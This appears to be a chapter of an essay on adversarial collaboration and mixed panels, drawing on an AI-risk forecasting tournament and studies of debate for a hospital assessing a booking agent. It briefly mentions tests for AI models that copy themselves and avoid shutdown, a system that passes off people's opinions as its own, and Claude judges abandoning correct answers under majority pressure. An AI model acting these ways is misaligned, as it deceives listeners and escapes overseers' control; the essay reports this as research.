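The best-documented attempt on a question about AI ended very differently. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a spring 2023 project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

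The sceptics and the concerned participants read, forecast and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The concerned group's median was therefore 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

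The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model that could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this question would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. The two groups' best questions were mostly different, with the concerned group's about research on keeping AI under control and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

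Some apparent disagreements turned out to be small. Both groups thought there was roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing. They differed far more about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

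This disagreement rested on different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

### Whether lack of convergence is failure

The disagreement between the project's two groups doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was irrational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they start with the same priors, all know each other's final probabilities and know each other to be rational. But people rarely start with the same priors, and these two groups plainly didn't, so they could have understood each other perfectly and still disagreed. Each group summarised the other's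 arguments well, which counts against simple misunderstanding.

One reader of the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum sided with the sceptics. The reader wrote that if a long argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough, and that people who think they are saving the world have more reason to cling to it. That is a fair point about the argument, but the sceptics' assumption of slow change might equally have kept them from giving it enough weight. The institute doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either. It found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

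Superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It checked 38 forecasts from an earlier tournament with 169 people, on subjects that included climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Neither sceptics nor specialists therefore had a strong reason to defer to the other group.

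Convergence is a poor measure of success because two people can converge on a mistake. The project failed to settle its question, but it had scientific value because it replaced a vague quarrel with a list of specific disagreements and predictions with set dates. That would be much less useful to a hospital that has to decide within days. The hospital should save adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a quick test can resolve.

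### Running a mixed panel

For other disagreements, the hospital can use a panel:

1. Recruit equal numbers of people who like and dislike the developer, going by ratings collected beforehand, and add some who have no strong feelings.
2. Before anyone discusses the analysis, collect a private probability and written reasons from each person.
3. Circulate the reasons without names. Ask each side to summarise the other's best argument until the other side accepts the summary.
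4. Collect a second private probability, and ask which reason, if any, changed it.
5. Report the average and the spread from both rounds, along with any objection that nobody answered.

Carro and colleagues' data show why recruitment matters. They sorted 216 of their participants into 72 hypothetical groups of three and took each group's majority vote. Reading a debate helped both groups in which most people had started with a true general belief and groups in which most had started with a false one. After the debate, the first kind were right 83.3 percent of the time, while the second kind were right only 41.7 percent of the time, up from 19.4 percent.

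Votes weighted by confidence did slightly better overall than simple majorities, 65.3 percent against 62.5 percent, but the difference was only two groups out of 72. Weighting by confidence could also backfire on a panel whose members were chosen for their loyalties, since the most partisan members may be the most confident.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent when small groups talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. A hospital that is short of time could circulate written reasons and skip the meeting.

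The second round needs careful reading. Suppose five admirers of the developer start at 80 percent and five critics start at 40 percent.

| Panel | Admirers | Critics | Average | Gap between sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% → 45% | 40% → 35% | 60% → 40% | 40 → 10 points |
| Second | 80% → 60% | 40% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 40 → 0 points |

The second panel agrees completely, but its members may only have settled on a midpoint between their views. If the admirers on the first panel say they changed their minds because nobody had tested hostile requests, that panel has identified a gap in the testing. Reporting an average of 60 percent without the spread would also leave readers unable to tell whether all ten people said 60 or half said 80 and half said 40.

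Because of the effect that Little and Nunnari found, people who argue a case for the panel shouldn't also vote on it.

### Rejecting what an opponent proposes

Suppose Daniel proposes the 100 hostile requests and Ruth refuses because they seem to her like the sort of obstacle he would invent, though she might have welcomed the same idea from a friend. Ross and Stillinger (1991) studied this tendency to reject a proposal because an opponent made it, and called it reactive devaluation. It can ruin an adversarial collaboration before the test begins.

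Some suspicion is reasonable, since Daniel could have designed a test that no system would pass. Ruth can check this by asking whether the requests are harder than any the agent will get at work. If they aren't, the fact that Daniel wrote the test is no reason to refuse it.

The organiser can avoid much of the problem by presenting every proposal as coming from "a member of the panel". *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models in decisions, describes a more elaborate system by Lee and colleagues. People in the minority tell an AI system their opinion privately, and it presents the opinion to the majority as its own. This protects the speaker but misleads the listeners about the opinion's source, and they may discount it if they dislike AI. The same review reports that Chiang and colleagues had an AI system oppose the majority on principle, and that this did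 little to help groups use AI advice well.

### Social pressure and false balance

Panel members may also give in to the majority without being persuaded. Carro and colleagues saw clear signs of this in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the panels had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 percent, and the panels became less accurate. Minority judges with the right answer gave it up somewhat more often than minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it.

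Panels of seven that mixed different models did better, with accuracy rising from 58.3 to 64.3 percent during discussion. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Either way, asking the same model seven times gives an organisation little independent judgement.

The human participants showed little sign of such pressure, but they were strangers in an online chat. A junior nurse may find it harder to contradict the head of department who bought the booking agent. Private second verdicts protect her only if the head of department can't find out what she wrote.

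The opposite danger is treating two sides as equally credible when one is right. Suppose an analysis has a 5 percent chance of being sound, but critics put it at 10 percent and admirers at 80. A balanced panel would average 45 percent, which is far less accurate than the critics' estimate. Opposite errors cancel only when the truth lies between the two sides, and choosing panelists for their loyalties doesn't guarantee that it will.

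Debate carries a similar risk because it supplies an advocate for the wrong answer. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who were right at first and at least 70 percent confident, 13 percent gave up the correct answer after a debate. That was half the rate among judges who heard from a single adviser, but those judges would still have done better without a debate.

An organiser should balance a panel by how its members feel about the developer and leave them free to reach the same conclusion. The panel need not debate whether any of the 400 requests was hostile, because someone can check the record. For questions that take longer to settle, the hospital can keep each member's private verdicts and score them once the answer is known. If the critics have been right about this kind of analysis far more often than the admirers, their estimates should count for more next time.
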